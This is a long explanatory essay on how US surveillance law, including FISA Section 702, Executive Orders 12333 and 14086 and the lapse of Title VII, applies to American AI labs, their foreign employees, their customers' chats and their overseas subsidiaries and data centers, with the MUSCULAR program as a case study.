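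The password falls under a separate exception to the five-year limit. The NSA may keep "technical information", including encryption keys and credentials, for as long as it uses it to break codes or make data readable. The agency would hold a working password without the lab's knowledge. The exception doesn't authorize anyone to log in to the server, however, and if the server belonged to the lab and was in California, logging in would generally require a court order.

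The benchmark e-mail is the likeliest to reach a report. An analyst might write that the engineer has learned from an employee of "a named U.S. company" that its unreleased model handles long documents badly. ODNI gives that phrase as an example of masking. The NSA can reveal the lab's name to a reader who needs it for official duties if at least one further condition holds. The need to understand the intelligence is one such condition, and evidence of a crime is another. Three more could apply to a lab:

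- The lab has consented, or the information about it is already public.
- The lab may be a target of a foreign power's intelligence activities.
- The name is necessary to understand or assess a communications or network security vulnerability.

A leading lab can easily meet the condition about foreign intelligence activities, since the NSA said in December that foreign services were targeting the labs' models, research and people. An NSA employee who assesses the lab's security could also plausibly claim to need the name. Learning it might improve the assessment, because the assessor would find out about a leak that the lab had missed. But the assessor would also know things about the lab that it never chose to disclose and has no chance to explain.

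The condition about crime could apply if the researcher had attached code that American law bars from export. The NSA could then send the e-mail to the FBI without removing the researcher's name.

If the NSA can't understand the technical content of an e-mail, it may also give the unminimized text to a foreign government for translation or analysis. The foreign specialists may use the text only to help the NSA and may not keep a permanent record of it. Ordinary reports to foreign governments follow the same rules on naming US persons as reports to American readers.

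Under FISA, information about a US person counts as foreign intelligence only if it is "necessary" to a purpose such as national defense, while information about a foreigner need only relate to that purpose. In February 2025, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected the drugs certification because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out the stricter test for US persons. It approved a corrected version in April. The court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) on the other three topics explains that the court had accepted similar procedures for them, partly because those topics mostly concern foreign powers and their agents. The drugs program would reach many people with no ties to a foreign power, and so would collect more irrelevant messages about Americans.

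### What the official figures count

ODNI's report gives some idea of how often this happens. Its figures for US persons include companies as well as people, but don't show how many were companies.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated foreign targets under Section 702 | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| US-person terms for searching message contents (NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center) | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
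| NSA searches of metadata alone, using US-person terms | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |
| US-person terms the FBI searched (years ending in November) | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| NSA reports containing a US-person identity, masked or open | 4,028 | 3,944 | 4,043 |
| NSA reports openly naming at least one US person | 1,243 | 1,531 | 2,000 |
| US-person identities the NSA unmasked on request | 31,330 | 12,873 | 24,487 |

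The number of targets rose by 20% in 2025. More targets probably mean more incidental collection, though the amount also depends on whom the targets write to. Among NSA reports that contained a US-person identity, the share that named at least one US person openly also rose, from 31% in 2023 to about half in 2025. ODNI doesn't explain this increase, but it attributes the high unmasking figures for 2023 and 2025 to a single report each year, both about foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure. Many of the unmasked identities probably belonged to the hackers' intended victims, which may well have included companies.

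The search figures are harder to interpret because the NSA counts each term it approves for searching message contents once, however often analysts use it. Daily searches for a lab's e-mail domain could therefore add only one to the total, while separate searches for its employees' addresses could add dozens.

Very few US persons are surveillance targets. ODNI estimates that FISA orders based on probable cause covered 49 of them in 2025. A lab that appears in an intelligence report is therefore much more likely to be there because an agency was surveilling someone else.

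No official figure shows how many US-person communications the agencies acquire under Section 702. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists this gap among the concerns critics raised with Congress before the last renewal. Officials have argued that analysts could not count these communications without investigating people of no intelligence interest just to find out who was American. That objection is reasonable for anonymous webmail accounts but much weaker for a company with its own domain, since a computer could count the messages to and from that domain without anyone reading them.

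ODNI also doesn't report how many targets the agencies have, or how many US-person messages they collect, under Executive Order 12333. The figures for NSA reports may reflect some of that material, because the NSA can't readily tell which source supplied a name when a report combines several.

### Why reverse targeting is hard to police

An NSA officer curious about the San Francisco lab might think of targeting the engineer in Moscow to read the researcher's e-mails. The ban on reverse targeting applies if "the purpose" is to target "a particular, known person" the agency reasonably believes is in the United States. The ban also covers the lab, because FISA's definition of a person includes companies.

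The NSA must write a factual explanation for each address it tasks, and the Justice Department reviews every targeting decision. These checks should catch an officer who targets a foreign florist because the florist writes to a lab. They are much less likely to catch an officer who targets a Moscow engineer for the same reason if the engineer has real foreign intelligence value, because the officer could then write a truthful explanation without revealing the motive.

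Evidence of the real purpose might appear later if the officer keeps searching the engineer's mail for the lab's name, writes reports that are mostly about the lab, or continues the collection after the engineer has left the defense business. The Justice Department reviews the NSA's approvals of US-person search terms and its reports containing US-person information, so a reviewer could in principle infer the purpose. But the reviewer would need to see a pattern, which one or two useful e-mails about a lab would not establish.

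The ban on reverse targeting may also miss collection with mixed motives, because the phrase "the purpose" suggests that it applies only if the person in the United States is the main or only reason for the collection. The ban would also no longer cover the researcher if they moved to London, though a separate clause would still stop the NSA from targeting them directly.

A bill that four senators introduced in February 2026 would change some of this. The U.S. Senate's *Security And Freedom Enhancement Act of 2026* (2026), known as S. 3893 in the renewal debate, would prohibit reverse targeting of US persons as well as people in the country. It would also have the surveillance court review targeting decisions. Although a judge would find it just as hard to tell what an officer was thinking, the judge would be independent of the executive branch.

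### The dispute over a warrant

The warrant debate in Congress is about what agencies may do with the researcher's e-mails once they have them. The government would need probable cause to read the researcher's mail directly. But an agency can get some of the same mail without probable cause by searching its database for the researcher's name, which is why the Brennan Center calls these "backdoor searches".

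Supporters of a warrant also distrust the alternative, Justice Department audits. In CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026), Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology objects that the audits leave the executive branch to police itself and depend on the FBI to log its searches properly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation took the hardest line just before the law lapsed, in Guariglia's *The 702 Ultimatum* (2026), subtitled "Warrant Requirement or Bust".

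Intelligence officials reply that a warrant would badly slow urgent investigations. A search also gathers nothing new, because the agency already lawfully holds the messages. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told CyberScoop that the 2024 reforms had produced a "dramatic drop" in searches for Americans. Critics dispute the size of the drop because the official count left out searches that FBI staff made with a filtering tool. The reforms may also have made FBI agents reluctant to make proper searches, a concern that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a government watchdog, raised in a report summarized by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

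The government also says that Section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). That is a good argument for collecting foreigners' messages, but it has little bearing on whether to require a warrant for searches for Americans, because the figure doesn't show how much of the intelligence came from those searches.

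The courts have not settled whether the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for these searches. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* examines a case in which a federal trial judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI needed a warrant for some of its searches. That ruling doesn't bind other courts, and in March 2025 the surveillance court found that the agencies' search procedures, which had no general warrant rule, satisfied the amendment.

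The officials' best argument for searching for a lab's information without a warrant is that the lab may be a victim. If the NSA suspects that Russian hackers are planning to steal a lab's model weights, it may want to search its database for the lab's domain and warn the company. No judge could issue an ordinary probable-cause warrant for that search, because nobody suspects the lab of anything. In 2025, the FBI recorded 786 search terms that it used mainly to protect the US person it was searching for, about a tenth of its total.

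The Senate bill deals with much of this. An analyst could run the search but would generally need a court order to read any contents it returned, except in emergencies, with consent, or for "certain defensive cybersecurity queries". A lab that wanted warnings could consent in advance to searches for its own name. The rule would also cover a search made even partly to find information about a US person, so an analyst could not avoid it by searching the engineer's address for material on the lab. But an analyst reading the engineer's mail for other reasons could still come across the researcher's e-mails.

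### When the target is a lab's customer

When a foreign official asks an American company's chatbot to improve a diplomatic note, or a foreign hacker asks it to fix malware, a copy stays on the company's servers. If either user is a lawful target, the NSA may want the whole conversation history. The lab's status as a US person protects the company from being targeted, but not its foreign customers.

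The NSA's 2024 procedures treat a message as a "communication of a United States person" whenever a US person is a party to it. They don't address chatbots, and it is unclear whether an American lab is a party to its model's conversations. If it is, because its model writes the answers, every chat with a foreign customer is a US person's communication and the minimization rules protect it. If the lab only carries other people's messages, as an e-mail company does, the rules generally don't protect the chat unless it mentions an American. The procedures predate most of the public's use of chatbots for private matters.

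To get the chats under Section 702, the government would need the help of an "electronic communication service provider". Until 2024 the definition covered:

- telephone and other telecommunications carriers
- services that let users send or receive electronic communications
- "remote computing services", which offer the public computer storage or processing over a network
- other communication providers with access to messages in transit or in storage
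- the officers, employees and agents of any of these

The 2024 law added any other service provider with access to "equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants after critics warned that a coffee shop with a router could qualify. According to CyberScoop, the reported aim was to reach data centers, though the government has never confirmed this. The Biden administration promised to use the new wording only for the kind of business that had prompted it. The Trump administration has made no such promise, and Senator Warner's attempt to clarify the text never became law.

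AI labs probably fall within the definition, and probably did before 2024. Google is the easiest case because it runs Gmail. A company whose main product is a chatbot fits well under "remote computing service" because it processes what users type and usually stores the conversations. A lab could argue that it is only talking to its own customers, and courts have sometimes accepted a similar argument from online shops. That argument gets harder to make as labs add shared chats and agents that send e-mail for users. Even if it succeeded, the 2024 wording would probably cover the data center where the lab keeps the conversations.

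The Senate bill would end the 2024 expansion and limit what the government can demand of certain providers, while H.R. 8035 would restore Section 702 and keep the wider definition. The difference matters more to the companies that house a lab's servers than to the lab itself, which would probably remain a remote computing service under the old wording.

Transparency reports can't show whether labs already receive these demands. OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for user data, but federal law lets companies report national security demands only in broad bands. The narrowest band is 0 to 99 a year for all types combined, so a company that publishes it may have received 99 demands or none. If a company chooses to report FISA demands separately, it must use wider bands and wait 540 days before counting the first demands about a new product. No AI lab appears to have said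 publicly that it has received a Section 702 directive.

### Does compelled access remove the temptation?

An agency that wants foreign users' conversations has a stake in how a lab protects them. Suppose the NSA is reviewing the security of a lab that is choosing between two designs. In one, the company stores chats for a year and its engineers can decrypt them. In the other, sealed hardware processes each chat and then deletes it, so neither a thief nor the company can read it later. The second design is safer for users, but it would leave the agency with much less to collect. The reviewer's advice could therefore affect how much intelligence the agency gets, even if nobody at the NSA targeted the lab.

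The natural reply is that the NSA has no reason to keep a lab's security weak, because it can demand the data. The company can challenge such a demand, called a directive, before the surveillance court, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the court can hold the company in contempt if it loses and still refuses. Breaking into the lab would be riskier, and inside the United States it would generally be illegal without a court order. Weak security would also let Russian or Chinese spies read the same conversations, so an agency that can lawfully demand the data should want the lab to be secure.

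This is a good reply to the fear that the NSA would break into a lab's American servers to read foreigners' chats, but the history of compelled access is less reassuring about servers elsewhere. In 2013 the Washington Post reported, based on documents Edward Snowden leaked, that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying traffic between Google's and Yahoo's data centers abroad. Both companies were already subject to demands under Section 702, so the agencies evidently still saw a use for covert access when compelled access was available.

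It might not, for several reasons. A directive covers particular foreign targets within the approved topics, so an agency can't use one to browse a lab's customers for interesting people. The agency also has to tell the company which accounts it cares about, and the NSA may hesitate to do that if it thinks a foreign service has recruited someone on the lab's staff. And a demand for stored chats produces nothing if the lab hasn't stored any, so the reply does not remove the agency's stake in the choice between the two designs.

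The reply also depends on a law that Congress has allowed to lapse. If the remaining authority runs out, the government will generally need a Title I order to compel a lab to hand over a foreign user's chats. It could probably get one for an intelligence officer, but it might not be able to get one for the engineer in Moscow, who only works for an army supplier. Without one, the NSA would have more reason to look for another way to get the engineer's chats.

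## Lab employees who are not US persons

An American AI lab is a US person, but its employees don't gain that status by working there. An engineer on a work or student visa is not a US person, even after years of living in California and waiting for a green card. The engineer becomes one only when the government grants lawful permanent residence, which the green card proves. Annual limits by country of birth make the wait longest for people born in India and China, where many AI researchers come from.

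Analysts often don't know a person's immigration status. Under the NSA procedures of July 2024, they must presume that anyone known to be in the United States is a US person, unless the agency identifies the person as a foreigner without permanent residence or the circumstances make that a reasonable belief. They presume that people abroad or in an unknown location are not US persons. The National Counterterrorism Center's *Section 702 Minimization Procedures* (2024) sets the same rule for people in the country. A visa-holding engineer in San Francisco therefore gets a US person's protection by default and loses it when an analyst learns about the visa. An American in the lab's London office lacks that protection until the agency learns that they are American.

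The current procedures may differ, but the surveillance court's March 2026 ruling is still secret. The privacy group EPIC sued in November to get it (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*).

### How many researchers hold visas

No leading lab appears to publish how many of its researchers are on visas. The best available figures measure where researchers come from or whether they stay:

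- MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, looked at authors of papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The figures include universities and show where people studied, not their citizenship.
- The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, reported in 2025 on 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019. It found that 87 still did. Many of them have probably obtained green cards since.
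- An unofficial list of 44 people in Meta's superintelligence group circulated in July 2025. The investor who posted it put the share of first-generation immigrants at 75% and the share from China at half. First-generation immigrants include naturalized citizens.

Immigrants make up a large part of the research workforce. The share on visas must be smaller, but these figures don't show by how much.

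### At a desk in San Francisco

Suppose an Indian engineer works for a Delaware lab on an H-1B skilled-worker visa. The engineer's former supervisor now runs an AI program at India's defense ministry and still writes to ask for advice.

The NSA can't target the engineer under Section 702 while they are in San Francisco, because the US Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States* bars targeting anyone known to be in the country, whatever their nationality. To read the engineer's messages directly, the government would need a Title I order, as it would for a citizen. That order would require the Attorney General's approval and a judge's finding of probable cause that the engineer was an agent of a foreign power.

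It is easier to find that a visa holder is an agent of a foreign power, because Congress wrote a broader list of agents for people who are not US persons. Suppose a lab engineer on a visa also has a paid post at a research institute that belongs to a foreign government ministry, and does the institute's work from California. That alone would make the engineer an agent of a foreign power, even if the work was harmless. A green-card holder with the same post would count as an agent only under the stricter test for US persons.

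The tests also differ for suspected spies. The government must show that a visa holder is acting for a foreign power that runs clandestine intelligence operations in the United States against American interests, but it need only show that the circumstances indicate that the person "may engage" in such operations. FISA also forbids a judge to treat a US person as a foreign agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as giving speeches, but it has no matching rule for visa holders. Still, neither foreign citizenship nor giving a former supervisor friendly advice meets any of these tests by itself.

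Surveillance of the engineer's work account under a Title I order would collect whole threads, including messages from colleagues. The usual minimization rules would apply to the American colleagues' messages.

The NSA could also target the supervisor in Delhi under Section 702 and collect the engineer's replies incidentally. The NSA's procedures let it keep, use and share foreigners' communications "in any form" that other laws and policies allow, so a report could name the engineer, who is on a visa, where it would mask a citizen's name. The lab and any American colleagues in the thread would still be protected as US persons.

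An analyst could also search the database for the engineer's name without the advance approval from NSA lawyers that a US person's name requires. According to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, any search must aim to find foreign intelligence, have a specific factual basis and avoid retrieving unnecessary material. A search that met these requirements could still return threads in which American colleagues took part.

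### On holiday abroad

When the engineer flies to Delhi for two weeks, they become a foreigner abroad, so the NSA can target them under Section 702. An NSA analyst makes that decision, as with any Section 702 target, and no judge has to approve the individual choice. The analyst could justify the targeting by the engineer's knowledge of the ministry's program, but not by their knowledge of the lab's models.

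The NSA could also intercept the engineer's messages outside the United States under Executive Order 12333 and the Department of Defense's *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2021), again without a judge or the Attorney General approving the individual target. If a green-card holder were on the same trip, the NSA could not target them under Section 702, and it would need at least a finding of probable cause by the Attorney General to search their phone secretly.

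The agencies would collect colleagues' messages to the engineer incidentally, and the two-week trip might expose more than two weeks of them. Section 702 bars the agencies from intentionally acquiring a message if they know that the sender and all recipients are in the United States "at the time of the acquisition". The NSA's definition of a domestic communication also refers to the time of acquisition. Suppose the engineer and five colleagues wrote a thread in San Francisco in March, and the NSA obtained the engineer's stored mail in August, during the trip. Read literally, the ban would not cover the thread, because one participant was abroad when the NSA acquired it. There seems to be no public account of whether the agencies read the rule this way.

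If the lab uses Google or Microsoft for e-mail, the government can send its demand to that company, and the lab might never learn of the collection.

Once the NSA learns that the engineer has returned, it must stop collecting under Section 702, as it must for any target who enters the country. But it may tell the FBI that the engineer has arrived and where they are, and the FBI could then seek a Title I order if it had enough evidence.

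Foreigners who apply to travel to the United States may face another check, in which the NSA searches its Section 702 data for their links to terrorism or international drug trafficking. The State Department and the Department of Homeland Security decide whether to admit them. A new recruit applying from Delhi could go through this vetting, but the engineer probably would not, because the NSA's procedures exclude anyone it knows, or should know, lives in the United States. PCLOB doesn't list espionage or technology theft among the things the searches look for, so a visa is not proof that the NSA has cleared its holder of spying.

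### Working from a foreign office

If the lab moves the engineer permanently to Zurich, the same authorities apply as during a holiday abroad, but collection no longer has to stop at the end of a trip. The NSA can keep targeting the engineer for as long as it expects to obtain foreign intelligence and the law allows the program to run.

The engineer's account would carry far more of the lab's business than during a holiday, including daily threads with colleagues in San Francisco. The usual minimization rules would apply to the American participants. Some minimization would also apply to a thread among foreign engineers in Zurich if it mentioned the lab or an American colleague, unless it revealed only public information about them.

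A green-card holder who made the same move would be better protected. The NSA must keep presuming that a known permanent resident is a US person until it obtains a court order or a signed form ending that status, or decides after consulting the Justice Department that the status has ended.

### What still protects foreign staff

Under Section 702, the government must certify that obtaining foreign intelligence is "a significant purpose" of the collection. It could not target the engineer in Zurich merely to follow the lab's next model, but the collection could have other purposes besides foreign intelligence.

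The ban on reverse targeting, which is targeting someone abroad in order to collect on a particular person in the United States, also protects visa holders in San Francisco. But a non-US engineer who works for the lab from Zurich would be an unusually good pretext for reading the lab's messages, because the engineer writes to the lab every day and may have real intelligence value.

Executive Order 14086, issued in October 2022, extends some privacy protections to foreigners. Signals intelligence must be necessary to advance an approved intelligence priority and proportionate to it, and agencies must consider less intrusive sources. If the NSA could learn about the Indian ministry's program from public contracts, it would have a weaker case for reading the engineer's mail. The order also lists twelve legitimate objectives and four prohibited ones. Agencies must generally apply the same standards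 to keeping and sharing foreigners' personal information as they apply to Americans', which restricts the NSA's freedom to use foreigners' messages "in any form".

The order still appears to be in force. In May, *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) reported that European privacy advocates feared Trump would weaken or rescind it, but that he had not done so. In April, PCLOB's staff listed it among the current limits on Section 702. The EU-US data transfer agreement relies on the order, and *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that officials on both sides were still defending the agreement in November. A challenge to the agreement is pending before the EU's highest court.

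It is harder to establish how much the order restrains the agencies. PCLOB (2025) found in September that they had updated their policies to comply, but that is mainly evidence about their written rules. The board also had only one member at the time, because Trump had removed three others that January. One of the twelve objectives is to improve the agencies' means of collection in support of the other objectives, which could permit collection on an engineer who knows how to get into a useful system. The president can add objectives, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

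The order's complaints process would do little for the engineer in San Francisco. A complaint must concern personal data that reached the United States from an approved country, and most approved countries are in Europe. The engineer could complain about messages sent from Zurich but not about those written in California. The process also created a review court, whose judges the president can remove. Scott counted only two complaints to that court.

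### When surveillance helps the lab

A lab may want the agencies to pay attention to its foreign staff. A foreign intelligence service can threaten an engineer's parents or offer money through an old friend, and the lab probably wouldn't notice either. The NSA might detect the approach by watching the foreign service, and could then warn the lab through the FBI before anyone stole its model weights.

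The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, shows why a warning could help. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. According to prosecutors, Ding began copying files in 2022, more than a year before Google noticed, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

This is a strong argument for counterintelligence, since stolen weights would hurt everyone at the lab. It also gives the agencies a legitimate reason to treat visa holders differently if a foreign government has more power over them. But once there is a suspect, the lab wants to cut off the engineer's access that day, while the agency may prefer to leave the engineer in place for months to learn who is giving the orders. The agency might also want to recruit an innocent engineer as a source on the Indian ministry,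 which could leave the lab with an employee who secretly reports to an intelligence service.

### What an assessor could learn from staff records

Anyone who assesses a lab's defenses against insiders has good reason to ask who can access the model weights. The White House memorandum of June 2026 also allows partnerships in which agencies help labs vet personnel. There appears to be no public account of a lab giving the NSA its staff records, but such records would be useful for surveillance as well as assessment.

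| Record | What the agency could learn | How that could help it collect |
|---|---|---|
| Staff list | Visa status, e-mail addresses, phone numbers | It ends the presumption that a visa holder in the country is a US person, and identifies accounts to target |
| Access logs | When and from where each person connects | They help show when an engineer is abroad and Section 702 is available |
| Vetting files | Relatives, former employers, foreign income | They may reveal contacts with foreign governments, or ways to recruit the engineer |

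Most of the protections for foreign staff would not cover these records. The NSA's minimization procedures for Section 702 define acquisition as the electronic collection of communications not intended for the agency, but the lab would hand these records over voluntarily. Executive Order 14086 covers signals intelligence, not personnel files. The Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts what federal agencies do with their files on individuals, protects only US citizens and permanent residents. The engineer would have to rely largely on whatever limits the lab negotiated, and the lab might care more about protecting its trade secrets than an employee's immigration file.

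The agency's interest in foreign staff could also affect its judgment as an assessor. It would have a reason to request names and nationalities even when job titles and levels of access would be enough to test the lab's controls. If it were already watching a foreign engineer, its assessors might know that someone with access to the weights was under suspicion, while its intelligence officers wanted to keep this from the lab. A complete security report would warn the lab, but the warning could end the surveillance.

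## Subsidiaries and data centers outside the United States

An American AI lab is usually a group of companies, with a Delaware parent at the top and subsidiaries in countries where it has staff, customers or servers. A subsidiary doesn't inherit US-person status from its parent. The lab's overseas operations can have weaker protection than its American ones because a foreign company may run them and because FISA applies mostly to surveillance inside the United States.

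### Each company counts separately

The Defense Department's manual, which NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022) reproduces with notes, does not count a subsidiary incorporated abroad as a US person, even if an American company owns all of it. FISA does not either, because among corporations its definition includes only those "incorporated in the United States".

An overseas branch that the parent hasn't incorporated separately is different because it is legally part of the parent. A federal rule on transfers of sensitive data to countries of concern makes the same distinction. Its examples, reprinted by CustomsMobile, treat a US company's foreign branch as a US person but not its foreign subsidiary, regardless of how much of the subsidiary the parent owns. That rule doesn't govern intelligence agencies, but it shows that the distinction isn't unique to the Pentagon.

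The distinction matters most for Google DeepMind, because Google does much of its AI research in London. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind Technologies Limited is still a British company, so it is not a US person. OpenAI and Anthropic each have an Irish subsidiary that serves users in much of Europe. These subsidiaries are not US persons either, though an agency would probably target them more for their customers' data than for research secrets.

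Under Executive Order 12333, the NSA could target a British subsidiary in London without a judge or the Attorney General approving that target, and the NSA's reports could name the company. The agency would still need a foreign intelligence purpose. The order defines foreign intelligence to include the capabilities of "foreign organizations", which literally covers a British subsidiary. On that reading, how well DeepMind's next model works could count as foreign intelligence, although how well a model built in California works would not.

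Executive Order 14086, the 2022 order on signals intelligence, makes that reading harder to use. Its objectives cover foreign organizations that threaten national security, a description that hardly fits a Google subsidiary. It also forbids collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage, though it allows collecting them to protect national security. DeepMind's American employees and Google itself remain US persons, so the usual minimization rules apply to what the NSA learns about them.

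### Where FISA applies

Congress defined "electronic surveillance" in FISA as any of four activities, each of which depends on someone or something being in the United States:

- intercepting the messages of a known US person who is in the United States by targeting that person
- intercepting a message on a wire or cable to or from someone in the United States, if the interception happens there
- intentionally intercepting a radio message when the sender and all the intended recipients are in the United States
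- using a monitoring device in the United States to get other information

A US intelligence agency therefore probably needs a court order to tap a cable between a lab's Norwegian data center and its San Francisco head office if the lab is the target, but not if the target is a Norwegian engineer who uses the same cable.

Breaking into the Norwegian data center to copy stored model weights would also fall outside the definition, because the agency would not be intercepting a message and the disk is not in the United States. FISA's title on physical searches covers only searches inside the United States. A lab's weights therefore lose most of the statute's protection when the lab stores them abroad, even if the Delaware parent owns the server.

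Executive Order 12333 governs most of the remaining collection. Congress's intelligence committees can question the agencies about programs under the order, but the government doesn't need a judge's approval to start one, and people rarely find out that they have grounds to sue. The American Civil Liberties Union's objection that these programs get "essentially no oversight from Congress or the courts", quoted by The Intercept (2014), therefore goes too far about Congress but is closer to the truth about the courts.

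### The court order that Congress let lapse

For 18 years, Title VII of FISA partly filled this gap for US persons. Before 2008, an agency that wanted to tap an American's international calls from outside the United States generally didn't need a court order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the FISA Amendments Act*. It needed only the Attorney General's approval under section 2.5 of Executive Order 12333. Title VII then added three sections about US persons abroad:

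- Section 703 covered collection inside the United States, such as obtaining a traveling American's e-mail from a California provider.
- Section 704 covered other methods for which the police would need a warrant at home, including wiretaps and searches on foreign soil.
- Section 705 allowed joint applications. It also let the Attorney General extend surveillance abroad if the court had already approved surveillance of the same person at home.

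Section 704 provided the important new protection by requiring a judge to find probable cause to believe that the person was abroad and was a foreign power or an agent, officer, or employee of one. But the judge could not review how the agency would carry out the surveillance, and could examine the minimization procedures only for their rules on sharing.

Section 704 was also hard to apply to companies. It protected a US person "reasonably believed to be located outside the United States", which makes sense for an engineer on a trip, but a company with its head office in San Francisco and a data center in Norway is arguably in both countries. If a court considered the company to be only in San Francisco, the section might not have covered a break-in at the Norwegian site.

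The repeal of June 12, 2026 removed all three sections. The sunset clause in U.S. Congress' *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2008) repeals Title VII as a whole, and U.S. Congress' *S. 4465* (2026) had only postponed the date from April 30. In its June briefing, the Congressional Research Service confirmed that sections 702 to 705 had all been repealed, though it analyzed only Section 702. Lawfare had warned in 2023, before an earlier deadline, that a lapse would end this protection for Americans abroad along with the disputed surveillance power.

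The transition rules may keep Section 702 collection going until March 2027, but orders under section 703 or 704 could last no more than 90 days. Any that the court issued just before the repeal would have expired by about September 10, and the court can no longer issue new ones. The transition rules preserve Title VII only "with respect to" the orders that continue, so the general ban in section 704 appears to have ended on June 12.

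The loss of section 703 may slightly help Americans abroad. That section had relaxed FISA's ordinary standards for collection inside the United States, and without it the government must generally meet the stricter test in Title I. The loss of section 704 leaves Americans abroad with less protection, because Title I doesn't cover most collection on foreign soil. The Attorney General's approval under section 2.5 is now a US person's main safeguard against that collection, as it was before 2008.

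This may change less than it seems to, because the Attorney General already had to approve each application under section 704, and section 2.5 requires a similar finding of probable cause. But a judge no longer reviews that finding, and an Attorney General whom the president can dismiss is a weaker check than a judge with life tenure. The Fourth Amendment still protects Americans overseas, though a federal appeals court held in 2008 that searches there must be reasonable but don't require a warrant.

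Under the manual, certain officials can also authorize surveillance of a US person abroad for up to 72 hours when getting the Attorney General's approval first isn't practical. They include the NSA's director and deputy director and, in some cases, a general or admiral stationed at the overseas location. One ground is a threat to life. Another is that a delay would lose significant foreign intelligence and substantially harm national security, provided there is probable cause to link the target to a foreign power. While section 704 was in force, the statute allowed only the Attorney General to approve emergency surveillance, and the government had to apply to the court within seven days.

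Congress could restore the court-order requirement, but renewing Section 702 wouldn't necessarily do so unless the renewal also restored the other sections of Title VII. The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would extend Section 702 for four years and includes a section on court supervision of collection that targets US persons.

### MUSCULAR

The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, tapped Google's and Yahoo's overseas links in a program called MUSCULAR. Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani revealed the program in the Washington Post on October 30, 2013.

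Google and Yahoo kept copies of users' data in several countries so that a failure at one site wouldn't destroy anyone's mail. They moved the data between sites over private fiber links they owned or leased. The companies encrypted many connections between users and their servers but left much of the traffic inside their own networks unencrypted. An NSA sketch used a smiley face to mark where Google removed the encryption.

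The agencies tapped these internal links outside the United States, reportedly with secret help from a telecommunications company. GCHQ fed the traffic into a buffer that held three to five days of data. NSA software decoded the companies' internal data formats, and filters selected what the agencies wanted to keep.

According to an NSA document from January 2013, the program had sent 181,280,466 new records to the agency's headquarters in the previous 30 days. The records included metadata, such as who had e-mailed whom and when, and content, such as text, audio and video. Yahoo's transfers of archived mail took up about a quarter of the daily collection and had little intelligence value, according to an internal memo.

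The Post reported that the NSA relied on Executive Order 12333. Section 704 was in force at the time but evidently didn't stop the program, probably because the agencies were looking for foreign users' messages and didn't treat Google or Yahoo as the target. The NSA could copy both companies' internal traffic in bulk even though they were US persons. This risk therefore predates the June 2026 repeal and would remain if section 704 were restored.

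The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, said on the day of the report that the agency had no access to the companies' servers without a court order. He didn't address the Post's main allegation, that the agency had tapped the links between data centers. In a written statement, the agency denied that it used the executive order to get around FISA or that it collected vast quantities of US persons' data this way. Outsiders couldn't check the second denial, because nobody published a count of the Americans whose messages had passed through the buffer.

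Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, said the company was outraged. Google had already begun encrypting the links between its data centers and had sped up the work after the first Snowden reports that summer. In March 2014, it announced that it encrypted every Gmail message moving inside its network. Yahoo finished encrypting its links by the end of that month. Microsoft, which feared that it was also a target, promised in December 2013 to encrypt traffic between its data centers by the end of 2014.

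MUSCULAR is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than of lawbreaking. The NSA, which was responsible for defending government networks and advised industry on security, knew about a serious weakness at two of America's largest technology companies. It used the weakness until the companies fixed it themselves, although it could have told them to encrypt the links.

The manual also lets the NSA survey private companies' transmission facilities to learn whether foreign intelligence services could intercept their traffic. The NSA's director or a delegate must approve the survey in writing, and the agency may not acquire the content of any transmission. It must get the company's consent beforehand, but only "when practicable". A lab with data centers abroad would benefit from such a survey, but the survey would also show the NSA where the lab's traffic is easiest to tap.

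### Where American labs compute abroad

American labs have spread their computing overseas since 2013, partly for cheap power and partly because foreign governments want AI infrastructure in their own countries. The companies announced all but the last of these sites in 2025. The announcements described plans, so the sites could be delayed or their tenants could change.

| Site | Owner | American user |
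|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42, an Emirati AI group with close ties to the ruling family, is building it | OpenAI and Oracle, as operators |
| Narvik, Norway | A joint venture of Nscale, a British company, and Aker, a Norwegian one | OpenAI as the first planned customer; Microsoft signed up later |
| Stargate UK, northern England | Nscale | OpenAI |
| Humain data center, Saudi Arabia | Humain, which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund controls | xAI |
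| Hamina, Finland (open since 2011) | Google, through a Finnish subsidiary | Google |

None of these sites clearly belongs to a US person. At the first four, the American lab is a tenant or an operator in a building someone else owns. Even Hamina, which most people would call a Google data center, belongs to Tuike Finland Oy. The parent may still own the servers or the data, but the contracts that would show this are rarely public.

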